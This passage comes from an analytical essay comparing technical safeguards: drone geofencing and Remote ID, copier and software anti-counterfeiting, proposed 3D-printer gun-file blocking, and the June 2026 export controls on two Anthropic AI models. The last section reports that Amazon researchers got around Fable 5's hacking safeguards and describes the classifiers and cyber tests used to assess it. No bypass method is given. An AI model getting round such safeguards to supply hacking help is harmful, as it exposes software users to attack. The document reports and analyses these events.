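The staggered European dates offer a better test. Researchers could compare drone sightings near airports in countries that lost the geofencing barriers early with sightings in countries that kept them longer, much as Dobkin and colleagues compared American states with and without limits on cold medicine. The data would be poor because people often mistake planes or stars for drones, and the comparison would have to end in January 2025, when the last countries lost their barriers.

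### What the Remote ID rule requires

In 2012, Congress barred the FAA from making rules for hobbyists' model aircraft. As drones became common, Congress told the agency in 2016 to develop a way to identify them remotely, and in 2018 it ended most of the hobbyists' exemption.

The FAA proposed its Remote ID rule in December 2019 and published the final version in January 2021. The proposal would have required drones both to broadcast to nearby receivers and to report over the internet, usually through a mobile phone network. The FAA dropped the internet requirement after discovering unanticipated difficulties. The final rule requires only a broadcast, by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth for example, which people nearby can receive on an ordinary phone.

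A drone with built-in Remote ID continuously sends these items:

- its serial number
- its latitude, longitude, altitude and speed
- the latitude, longitude and altitude of its control station, which is normally where the pilot is
- the time
- an emergency signal if something has gone wrong

The Remote ID signal does not contain the owner's name. The FAA keeps names in a separate registry, and only officials may match them to serial numbers. Remote ID duties depend on the type of drone.

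| Drone | Duty under the US rule |
|---|---|
| Factory-made since September 2022 | The manufacturer must build in Remote ID |
| Older or home-built | The owner can attach a broadcast module, which gives the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position, and must keep the drone in sight |
| No Remote ID equipment | The pilot must stay within an FAA-recognised area, such as a model flying club's field, and keep the drone in sight |
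| 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less, flown only for recreation | None |

Home-built drones are exempt from the manufacturing requirement, but their pilots still have to broadcast Remote ID or fly in a recognised area. The weight exemption is more generous, and it gives manufacturers a reason to build lighter drones. DJI sells several camera drones that weigh 249 grams, just under the limit.

Manufacturers had to comply with the Remote ID rule by 16 September 2022 and pilots a year later, but the FAA allowed both groups extra time. It acknowledged that many pilots might find compliance "difficult or impossible" by the deadline, and it held off penalising them until 16 March 2024. The FAA estimated that the American fleet already numbered about 2.4 million drones at the end of 2022, more than two-thirds of them recreational. Manufacturers could add Remote ID to some older models through a firmware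 update, but owners of the others needed a module.

DJI says it was the first company to operate remote identification. It launched AeroScope in 2017, more than three years before the FAA's final rule, though police needed DJI's own receivers to use it. This somewhat supports the persistence view, but it is hard to say how much DJI influenced the rule, because Congress had already asked for remote identification in 2016.

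### The RaceDayQuads ruling

Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot who owned the drone-racing shop RaceDayQuads, asked a federal appeals court to strike down the Remote ID rule. He argued that it amounted to constant government surveillance without a warrant, which the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.

The court rejected his challenge in July 2022. Judge Pillard (2022), in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, reasoned that people almost always fly drones in public, so they cannot reasonably expect the location of the drone or its pilot to stay private during a flight. She compared the Remote ID signal to a car's number plate, but noted that people can read the signal even when they are too far away to see the drone, and that the drone sends it only while operating.

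The ruling left room for later lawsuits. Brennan had described ways police might abuse Remote ID, such as tracking a pilot continuously or identifying someone at home. The court held that he had not shown any of this had happened to him or was about to, so it did not decide whether such uses would be lawful. It also dismissed his procedural complaints, including one that the FAA had not properly answered some of the roughly 53,000 public comments on its proposal.

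The decision meant that hobbyists who built their own drones could not avoid the rule on privacy grounds, but the rule was difficult to enforce against them.

### Police access to the signal

Police can use Remote ID to locate a drone's pilot and identify its owner. In principle, an officer with a suitable phone app can walk to the person holding the controls. Identifying the owner requires the FAA's registry. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found problems with both uses.

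The state, local and tribal police forces that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA had given them guidance on responding to drone incidents and on running their own drones, but not on reading Remote ID signals. One force thought Remote ID could help its work but did not know how to use it.

To get a drone owner's name, police had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who also handled matters such as drug smuggling by air. The country has roughly 18,000 police forces, or about 700 per agent. The agents typically answered within 48 hours, by which time a drone with a half-hour battery would have landed. All seven police agencies that GAO asked about this said that relying on an agent would significantly delay their response.

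The FAA was developing a connection to the registry, and the Department of Homeland Security was developing an app that would use it, but neither project had a timetable. The FAA could not start testing its connection because the app did not yet exist. In late 2024, when many people in the north-eastern United States reported mysterious drones overhead, Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool* found that local police still could not open the registry themselves.

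There are few reliable figures on how many pilots comply with Remote ID. Justice Department officials told GAO that it might help the FBI distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones flown for a criminal purpose. That works only if nearly everybody else broadcasts. Suppose one flight in 1,000 is malicious and sends no signal. If half of all harmless flights also send none, the chance that a silent drone is malicious is only 0.2%. If 99% of harmless flights broadcast, the chance rises to about 9%, which might justify sending an officer to look.

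On these assumptions, a default that reaches nearly all ordinary pilots helps police even against people who ignore it. The exemption for light drones weakens this effect because it adds harmless flights that lawfully broadcast no Remote ID.

### ArduPilot, Betaflight and home-built drones

Hobbyists can build their own drones instead of buying them from DJI or another manufacturer. They assemble a frame, motors, a battery and a *flight controller*, the small circuit board that keeps the drone steady. They then load free firmware, such as ArduPilot or Betaflight, onto the board. ArduPilot can fly a planned route and also runs on planes, boats and ground vehicles. Betaflight is popular for racing and acrobatics, where the pilot steers by hand while wearing video goggles.

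Volunteers write much of this software and publish the source code, so anyone can read and change it. DJI could send every customer a new map because it controlled the firmware, the app and the updates. An open-source project cannot force users to adopt a feature, since they choose their own settings and other programmers can publish a different version. ArduPilot, for instance, has geofencing, but the pilot draws the fence, often to stop the drone from flying away.

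Many racing drones also lack the equipment for geofencing because their builders leave out GPS to save weight. Without GPS, a drone cannot compare its position with a map. Pilots who need Remote ID for such a drone can attach a module that contains its own GPS receiver.

Home-building did little to weaken DJI's no-fly zones for casual users. Open-source firmware is free and regulators cannot recall it, which seems to support the futility view strongly. But building a drone takes time, some soldering and a lot of practice, and most people who want aerial photographs would rather buy one. Determined users could always build their own, though even they often preferred factory-made drones. For example, the court in Brennan's case noted reports that the Islamic State had modified commercially available drones to drop explosives.

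Some open projects also adopted Remote ID, though no regulator could require them to. ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source autopilot, added support for it, and ArduPilot's developers published free firmware for inexpensive transmitters. They could do this because the signal follows a public technical standard, for which programmers had already written open code. They did it partly to serve companies that build commercial drones on both systems and must obey the rule to sell them in the United States.

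Geofencing did not spread this way. No law required it, and each company set its own zones and procedure for unlocking them. An open-source programmer who wanted to copy DJI's geofencing would have had to maintain a worldwide map of restricted zones and decide which users to exempt.

### The FCC's listing of foreign drones

The US government took its most drastic action against DJI on national security grounds. On 22 December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List of equipment that it considers an unacceptable security risk. These components include communications and navigation systems, motors and batteries. Nearly every device that emits radio signals needs FCC authorisation before it can be sold, and listed products cannot get new authorisations.

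The FCC (2025) warned in its fact sheet that criminals, terrorists and hostile foreigners could use drones, and said the decision would help "unleash American drone dominance". The leading producer was foreign this time, and the United States hoped that its own manufacturers would catch up. During the encryption dispute, it had restricted its own leading companies and helped foreign rivals.

Mayer Brown's *Foreign-Produced UAS and Critical Components Added to FCC's Covered List* (2026) explains that, after the listing, owners could keep flying their drones and shops could keep selling models that the FCC had already authorised. DJI's existing range therefore remained available, but its new models could not enter the market.

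The FCC then both loosened and tightened the ban over much of 2026. Its notice of 24 July, FCC (2026), lists the exceptions so far. In January it exempted drones that the Pentagon had cleared for government use and products that count as American-made, and it later extended both exemptions to January 2028. In June it exempted toy drones. By late July, 17 companies had conditional approvals, which are open to foreign-made products whose makers agree to a plan for moving production to the United States. Most of the approved drones are for specialised work such as spraying crops, and none comes from DJI.

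Other measures targeted DJI's existing products. In January the FCC revoked some authorisations that DJI and Autel had received shortly before the listing, without publicly naming the models, according to *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. In July the FCC proposed to stop imports and sales of previously authorised equipment from nine companies, including XAG, which makes agricultural drones. Even if the FCC adopted the proposal, people could still fly drones they already owned, according to sUAS News' *FCC Drone Import & Marketing Ban* (2026), by Jonathan Rupprecht, the lawyer who had represented Brennan.

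The FCC also planned to ban companies it suspected of selling DJI products under other names (Moon, 2026, *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*). Selling drones under other names resembles rerouting drug precursors through other countries, but inspectors have more to examine with drones, which have to send and receive radio signals and are sold in ordinary shops.

In August the FCC proposed to ban even DJI models it had already approved if they carried thermal cameras, spraying equipment, or lidar, which measures distance with laser light (Popa, 2026, *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*). The FCC considers these features "military-grade", but farmers and rescue teams use them too. Of the people and organisations that responded, 98.6% opposed the plan (TechRadar, *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*). People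 who answer such consultations are mostly those with something to lose, so this percentage is weak evidence of general opinion. Even Skydio, DJI's main American rival, did not fully endorse the plan.

DJI is fighting the restrictions in court. It sued over the Covered List on 20 February 2026, Commercial UAV News reported. In August, in a separate case, an appeals court ordered a judge to reconsider whether DJI belongs on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The court found that the unclassified evidence did not show DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but allowed the judge to examine the classified evidence.

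### Safety defaults after DJI

DJI removed its no-fly zones 11 months before it was excluded from the American market, so the exclusion could not have ended them. This shows how fragile a voluntary default is. DJI kept the zones for over a decade while it led the market, then dropped them when it changed its mind, even though no competitor had overtaken it.

Remote ID does not depend on DJI in the same way, because any company that takes over DJI's customers has to build it into ordinary drones, just as a new maker of a generic drug has to meet the FDA's standards. Coverage could still fall if the change of supplier leads more people to buy toy drones, many of which are light enough to be exempt.

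No company has clearly replaced DJI for American hobbyists. Skydio stopped making consumer drones in 2023, and the companies with conditional approvals mostly serve businesses. Many pilots will probably keep their old DJI drones for years, which preserves whatever safeguards those drones have, including built-in Remote ID on the newer ones. Others may build their own, but they may find new parts harder to get because the FCC's listing covers important components as well as whole drones.

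The listing also created a safety problem for drones already in use. The FCC normally prohibits changes to authorised equipment once it is on the Covered List, and a firmware update can count as a change. Without an exception, DJI could have been unable to fix a security flaw or a Remote ID fault on drones that Americans were still allowed to fly. To prevent this, the FCC issued a waiver on 21 January 2026 for updates that protect consumers or keep the devices working. In May it postponed its restrictions on updates for certain foreign-made drones until 2029, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Expands Conditional Drone Approvals Under Covered List*.

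## Anti-counterfeiting safeguards in printers, scanners and image software

Counterfeiting money used to take a printing press, engraved plates and a lot of practice. Colour photocopiers, and later scanners and inkjet printers, automated most of the skilled work, and during the 1990s they became cheap enough for small offices and homes. Central banks worried that people who would never have learned engraving might now copy a few notes. *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) reports that small-scale counterfeiting increased as the equipment got cheaper.

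The US Treasury had been following the problem since July 1982, when it set up the programme described in the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Advanced Counterfeit Deterrence*. In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, formed a joint study group on colour copiers and scanners, according to Currency News.

Governments could hardly restrict the sale of photocopiers, so they asked manufacturers to build in safeguards against counterfeiting. Manufacturers agreed, although no statute required it. The banknote safeguards have lasted more than 20 years, whereas DJI dropped its no-fly zones for drones, which were also voluntary, after about a decade.

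### A pattern that copiers recognise

Banknote designers had long used fine lines that produce a visible interference pattern in a low-resolution copy. This stopped working once ordinary machines could copy at high resolution. Central banks then added a small pattern of circles to many of their notes, and manufacturers programmed colour copiers not to copy anything that carried it.

The public learned of this from *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), a one-page note dated 8 February 2002 by a computer scientist at Cambridge. It described five circles, each a millimetre wide and usually yellow, that appeared on pounds, marks and euros. The name combines "EUR" with Orion, the constellation the circles resemble.

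A copier that detects the pattern does not need a picture of every banknote. If a central bank issues a new note with the same circles, machines sold years earlier should recognise it without an update. Older machines therefore help to maintain this safeguard, whereas old web servers kept weak ciphers in use long after the export rules had ended.

### A module for image software

In May 2000 the G10 central bank governors authorised work on a system to deter counterfeiting on personal computers. The central banks formed the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group for this work, which produced the Counterfeit Deterrence System. The system uses a digital watermark from the American company Digimarc. The watermark is a subtle change to a note's artwork that software can detect. When a program with the system's detection module finds the watermark, it stops processing the image and displays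 the reason.

Many people first heard of the module in January 2004, when users of Adobe's Photoshop, the leading image editor, discovered that the latest version would not open scans of banknotes. Adobe confirmed that it had added the code at the central banks' request. That month the Federal Reserve said that a consortium of central banks was seeking help from hardware and software makers, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004). Some users who complained had lawful reasons to work with pictures of money, since many countries allow reproductions that nobody could mistake for real money.

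Adobe did not know how the anti-counterfeiting module worked. Murdoch's *Software Detection of Currency* says the details were secret even from developers whose programs used it.

This secrecy largely explains why free programs did not include the module. GIMP, a volunteer-maintained image editor, has a licence that requires anyone who distributes it to make its source code available. The central banks could not publish the module's code without showing counterfeiters how it recognises a note. GIMP's developers could have written their own detector, but they had no contract with a central bank and no company reputation to protect, and they could not have stopped others from removing it from later versions.

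A free image editor without the safeguard was therefore available from the day the module appeared. A counterfeiter who uses it still has to print the image, and some home printers also check for banknotes. This weakens the futility view, which implies that the free editor made the module pointless.

### Yellow dots that identify the printer

Many colour laser printers and copiers also add a code of tiny yellow dots to each page they print. The dots help investigators trace a counterfeit note to the machine that made it, but they do not stop anyone from copying money. Xerox developed such a code in the 1980s to calm fears that criminals would use its colour copiers to counterfeit money.

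*PC World* reported on 22 November 2004 that several manufacturers marked their output in this way and that governments used the marks to track counterfeiters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, then asked the public for sample pages. EFF's *Secret Code in Color Printers Lets Government Track You* announced in October 2005 that the group had broken one of the codes. EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print* explains that the dots from Xerox's DocuColor printers gave the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, admitted that the dots were part of a deal with selected manufacturers.

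The code had never been well protected. The team photographed the dots with a $60 children's microscope, worked out the pattern in about a week and spent less than $1,000, according to Cheung in *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*.

Researchers at the Technical University of Dresden later examined a much larger sample of 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found previously undescribed types of pattern, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). The university says almost all colour laser prints contain such dots. The sample was not random, and part of it came from a German research centre that had studied the dots in 2005, so it is better evidence of how many companies took part than of how common the dots are in today's printers. EFF had stopped updating its own list of printers in 2017 because it thought that probably all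 recent colour laser printers added some kind of tracking code, with or without yellow dots (Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots*).

### Why the manufacturers agreed

ohuiginn (2016), in *Tracking dots in printers*, asks how some twenty governments and a whole industry built a secret tracking system without any public discussion, and tries to answer from government documents, some of them released by the Federal Reserve. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's own answer is that companies volunteered because they recognised the harm that counterfeit money does. That may be true, but the agreements are private, so outsiders cannot check what else the companies were offered or threatened with.

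Commercial reasons probably mattered at least as much. A few companies, mostly Japanese and American, made nearly all the colour copiers, so the central banks had to persuade only a few firms. The banks also supplied the detection technology and worked with manufacturers so that it did not slow their products. A company that refused might have been publicly blamed for the next wave of counterfeits, and could have provoked a law.

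Refusing would also have won a manufacturer very few customers. Autel could advertise drones without forced geofencing because many law-abiding pilots wanted one. Hardly anyone with an honest use for a photocopier cares whether it can copy a €50 note, and no company could advertise that feature to counterfeiters.

Since the arrangement became public, the group has grown from 27 member banks in 2004 to 36 members from 35 countries, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *About CBCDG*. The group's current agreement with Digimarc runs to the end of 2029.

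### Counterfeiting since the safeguards

It is much harder to show that the safeguards reduced counterfeiting. At first sight, American figures suggest that they failed. According to the Secret Service, digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeit money found in the United States in 1995. In the 2013 fiscal year, inkjet and laser printers accounted for about 60% of the $88.7 million recovered.

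This increase does not show that the safeguards failed, because the number of people with a scanner and a colour printer grew enormously over the same period. Suppose 100 people a year counterfeit with a press, and cheap printers lead 1,500 more to try. If the safeguards stop 90% of these newcomers, the remaining 150 still make up 60% of all counterfeiters. The share of counterfeits made on digital equipment would have risen from zero to a majority even though the safeguards had prevented most of the harm.

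In *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), published three years after the software module appeared, the National Research Council still regarded advances in digital printing as a serious threat to the dollar. It looked mainly to new features in the notes for protection. Evidently it did not think that safeguards in printers and software had solved the problem.

Counterfeit dollars have nevertheless stayed rare. In a 2012 study for the Federal Reserve, the economists Ruth Judson and Richard Porter estimated that at most about one in 10,000 dollar notes worldwide was counterfeit. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes the number of counterfeit euro notes withdrawn each year, which is not comparable with an estimate of how many counterfeits are circulating at a given time.

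| Year | Counterfeit euro notes withdrawn | Per million genuine notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 899,000 | about 50 |
| 2021 | 347,000 | 12 |
| 2024 | 554,000 | 18 |

The safeguards are unlikely to explain the large fall in counterfeiting after 2015. Copiers had detected the circles since before 2002 and Photoshop had contained the module since 2004, yet counterfeiting was still high more than ten years later.

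Two other changes fit the dates better. Between 2013 and 2019 the ECB replaced its notes with a new series that was harder to imitate. Cash also fell from 79% of the number of payments in euro-area shops in 2016 to 52% in 2024, which gives counterfeiters fewer chances to pass fakes. The number of genuine notes kept rising because many people store cash without spending it, and that lowers the counterfeit rate even if the number of fakes stays the same.

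Manufacturers sold machines with the safeguards all over the world, so researchers lack a comparison country that would help separate these causes. They could instead compare banknotes that carry the circles with older ones that don't. But central banks usually add several security features at once, so the older notes are easier to counterfeit for other reasons too.

The safeguards probably deter some people from copying a note on impulse, since a refusal and an on-screen explanation are enough to make the act feel like a crime. Nobody has measured how many people they deter. The financial benefit may also be modest. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group itself says that counterfeiting generally costs society little overall, and that the people and businesses who receive the fakes suffer most.

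### The privacy objection

EFF objects to the yellow dots because they can link any page, including an anonymous leaflet or a whistleblower's letter, to the printer that produced it. Like a drone's Remote ID signal, the dots contain a serial number rather than a name, but a manufacturer's sales records or a search of an office may connect that number to a person. Governments obtained this ability for use against counterfeiters, but the dots appear on every page.

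In 2017 *The Intercept* published a leaked NSA report, and outside researchers read the date and the printer's serial number from dots visible in the published pages. Such dots can therefore expose a source, but the FBI said it identified the leaker, Reality Winner, from other records, such as the NSA's log of who had printed the report.

The central banks say in the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Counterfeit Deterrence System does not track how people use their computers, and that independent tests have confirmed this. This is a good reply for their own system, because a detector can block the copying of a banknote without reporting it to anyone. But it does not cover the yellow dots, whose purpose is to leave a record. Manufacturers could have adopted the circles and the software module without the dots, and printer buyers never got to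 choose.

### Laws to make 3D printers refuse gun files

American states are now trying something similar with 3D printers, which build objects layer by layer from a digital design. Some people use them to make parts for guns that have no serial number. Police reported to federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns recovered in crimes in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023, according to Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*. The figures do not show how many of these guns had printed parts.

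Officials began by asking companies to cooperate, as the central banks had. In 2025 the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, urged printer manufacturers including Bambu Lab and Creality to adopt technology that would detect gun designs, but nothing came of it, according to All3DP, a website about 3D printing. A group of prosecutors has since made the same request to Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge*.

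Two states have also passed laws that would require printers to check each design and refuse to print gun parts, but neither requirement is in force yet.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 27 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
| Who decides whether blocking is feasible | A working group of experts | The state's Department of Justice, from a standard by ASTM International |
| What happens if it is not feasible | The state need not write any rules until it is | The department can stop checking for a standard after 1 July 2029 |
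| When the sales ban would start | 2029 or later | One year after the state publishes its requirements |

New York's law (Public.Law, *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*) gives the working group a year to recommend standards and the state nine more months to turn them into rules. The law also covers machines that cut objects out of solid material. Officials may build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with companies that develop the detection software. They must prevent leaks because the library would be useful to people trying to make guns.

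California's version is weaker than its sponsors first proposed. According to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), earlier drafts required the state to write its own standards and publish a list of approved printers, and made it a crime to disable the blocking technology in order to make guns. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), removes these provisions and makes the ban depend on a standard from ASTM, a private body that writes technical standards. If ASTM had a suitable standard ready in July 2027 and the state then took the full two years it is allowed, the ban would begin in July 2030.

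Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, predicts that this will never happen, because gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless objects and no standard could tell them apart. That prediction is too confident. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* tested software on 28 known designs for a small part that converts a pistol into a machine gun, and on thousands of disguised versions of those designs. The best method missed only 2 of about 4,000 and raised no false alarms on 1,000 ordinary objects.

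The result is impressive but narrow. The test covered a single type of part, and the researchers accept that their software would miss a design that is not in its catalogue. A thousand ordinary objects is also a small sample. If the true rate of false alarms were 0.3%, the software would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 1,000 objects (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would wrongly refuse about 30 objects a year at a university that prints 10,000. The researchers want a rate below 1 in 10,000 before anyone uses such software, and say they need more data and computing power to demonstrate it.

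### Why guns are harder to recognise than banknotes

Central banks design banknotes, so they can add a mark for machines to recognise, but people who design printable guns have no reason to mark their files. A 3D printer would therefore have to recognise a gun part from its shape alone. Somebody would also have to keep adding new designs to the catalogue of gun parts it checks against, whereas old photocopiers need no such updates to recognise banknotes.

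Most 3D printers are also poorly equipped to check what they are printing. They follow a long list of simple movements, with no representation of the whole object. EFF argues that their small computers could not reconstruct the object from that list, so the check would have to run in the manufacturer's own design software or on a remote server. Requiring the manufacturer's software would tie customers to it. Using a remote server would send every design to somebody else's computer, so manufacturers could no longer reply, as the central banks have, that nothing leaves the machine.

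Honest customers therefore have more to lose than they did with photocopiers, especially people who print toys or film props that look like guns. (California exempts printers used only for film props.) This risk to customers may be why letters from prosecutors have achieved so little. Manufacturers are also harder to bring together than the copier companies were. *Blocking the Blueprint* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2024) attributes the rapid progress of consumer 3D printing partly to expired patents and a large online community of hobbyists. A new company can enter the market without anyone's permission, and skilled hobbyists can build a printer themselves.

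Schneier (2026), in *3D Printer Surveillance*, objects on principle that nobody can reliably stop a general-purpose computer from doing one particular thing. Photoshop also runs on general-purpose computers, but the central banks still thought it was worth adding a detector. They were satisfied with discouraging amateurs, and supporters of the printer laws hope for the same effect. Farrar, in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, describes this as a bet that added difficulty will discourage most people who might print a gun. Farrar also expects manufacturers to change their printers for every market if New York and California both require it.

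How well a safeguard in 3D printers would work depends on who prints guns. Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control, cites an 18-year-old in San Jose whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns. Someone that committed would probably look for a printer without the safeguard. A teenager who downloads a well-known design out of curiosity might not, and Columbia's software is good at recognising well-known designs. But one determined person can do far more harm with a gun than with a counterfeit note, so a safeguard that stops only casual users is less useful against printed guns than against counterfeiting.

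Even a perfect detector would take years to reach most users. The number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. Both laws restrict sales, so Americans who already own a printer can keep using it without blocking technology.

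## The June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic AI models

A company that runs its product on its own servers can withdraw it from every customer at once, without waiting for old machines to wear out. Anthropic withdrew its two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026, after the US Commerce Department barred it from letting foreigners use them without a licence. Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days.

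The order restricted access, as the old controls on encryption did. It concerned the models' ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic had treated this ability as dangerous. In April it had shared an earlier model, Mythos Preview, with only a limited group of companies and institutions because it thought a wider release was too risky, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

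### From release to shutdown and back

On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order creating a voluntary process for AI developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Officials told Anthropic that its next release would be the first test of the process, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

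Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that block most requests related to hacking and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order covering every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, late that evening.

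On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained in place. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, presumably because it had few users and the government could approve them by name. The same day, OpenAI said it would at first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners, as the government had requested.

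The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had promised to cooperate more closely on security and had trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks certain requests.

### The two accounts

The government and Anthropic agree that the dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how serious this was and how Anthropic reacted. The government's version comes mainly from an unnamed official who spoke to Fox Business and from David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, who is quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic's version comes from its own statements and from an unnamed source close to the company.

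| | The government's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass exposed | The full hacking abilities of the restricted model | A few minor flaws that weaker models could also find |
| The request to act | Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5 | Officials gave no details and asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes; it never refused a fix |
| Reaching the chief executive | The company said Dario Amodei was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
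| Why Fable 5 stayed on sale | Anthropic put a consumer product ahead of safety | Several layers of safeguards made it about as risky as models already on the market |

Nobody outside those phone calls can settle who said what. On the technical question, Anthropic's account has more support, because the company published its test results and the government has not published its evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane.

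Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account of CAISI's view is accurate, the department's experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

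Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

### A licence requirement by letter

BIS, which administers American export controls, can send a company an "is informed" letter telling that company alone that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. Kessler said other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not have to. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and sent some to NVIDIA as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

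Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about those services, but finds no precedent for using the regulation to impose a licence requirement on every foreigner in the world.

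Using a hosted model may not even count as exporting it. Under American rules, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has made a *deemed export* to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends it a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised companies that remote use of cloud software is not an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

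The government's best reply may be to point to *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If distillation can transfer much of a model's ability, access to the model starts to resemble access to the technology.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would persuade a court. Skilled programmers can work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a cyberweapon, but the letter restricted the models rather than particular kinds of answer.

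Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted from the court. The government had likewise changed its encryption rules before an appeals court could rehear Bernstein's case.

### Whether GPT-5.5 was a substitute

On the day of the order, Anthropic said anyone could get the same results from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By 30 June it had tested several models on the flaws described in Amazon's report. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. The report also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

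If these tests are right, the order could not keep those results from anyone. The tests don't show that GPT-5.5 could do everything Mythos 5 could.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides a partial check. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. This is weak evidence of a difference, since two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of comparisons this size.

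Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed almost equally well on individual tasks. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after the testers removed a limit on how much text it could process.

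GPT-5.5 was thus close to Mythos Preview in hacking ability, though probably somewhat behind it. It was likely a little further behind Mythos 5, since Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that Mythos 5 improved modestly on cyber benchmarks.

But GPT-5.5 is also American, and Commerce could have sent OpenAI the same letter. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Foreigners could switch to GPT-5.5 because the government had not restricted it, so its availability is weak evidence of diffusion abroad. Kimi K2.7 is better evidence, since American export licensing rules cannot stop a Chinese company from serving its customers.

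### Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag

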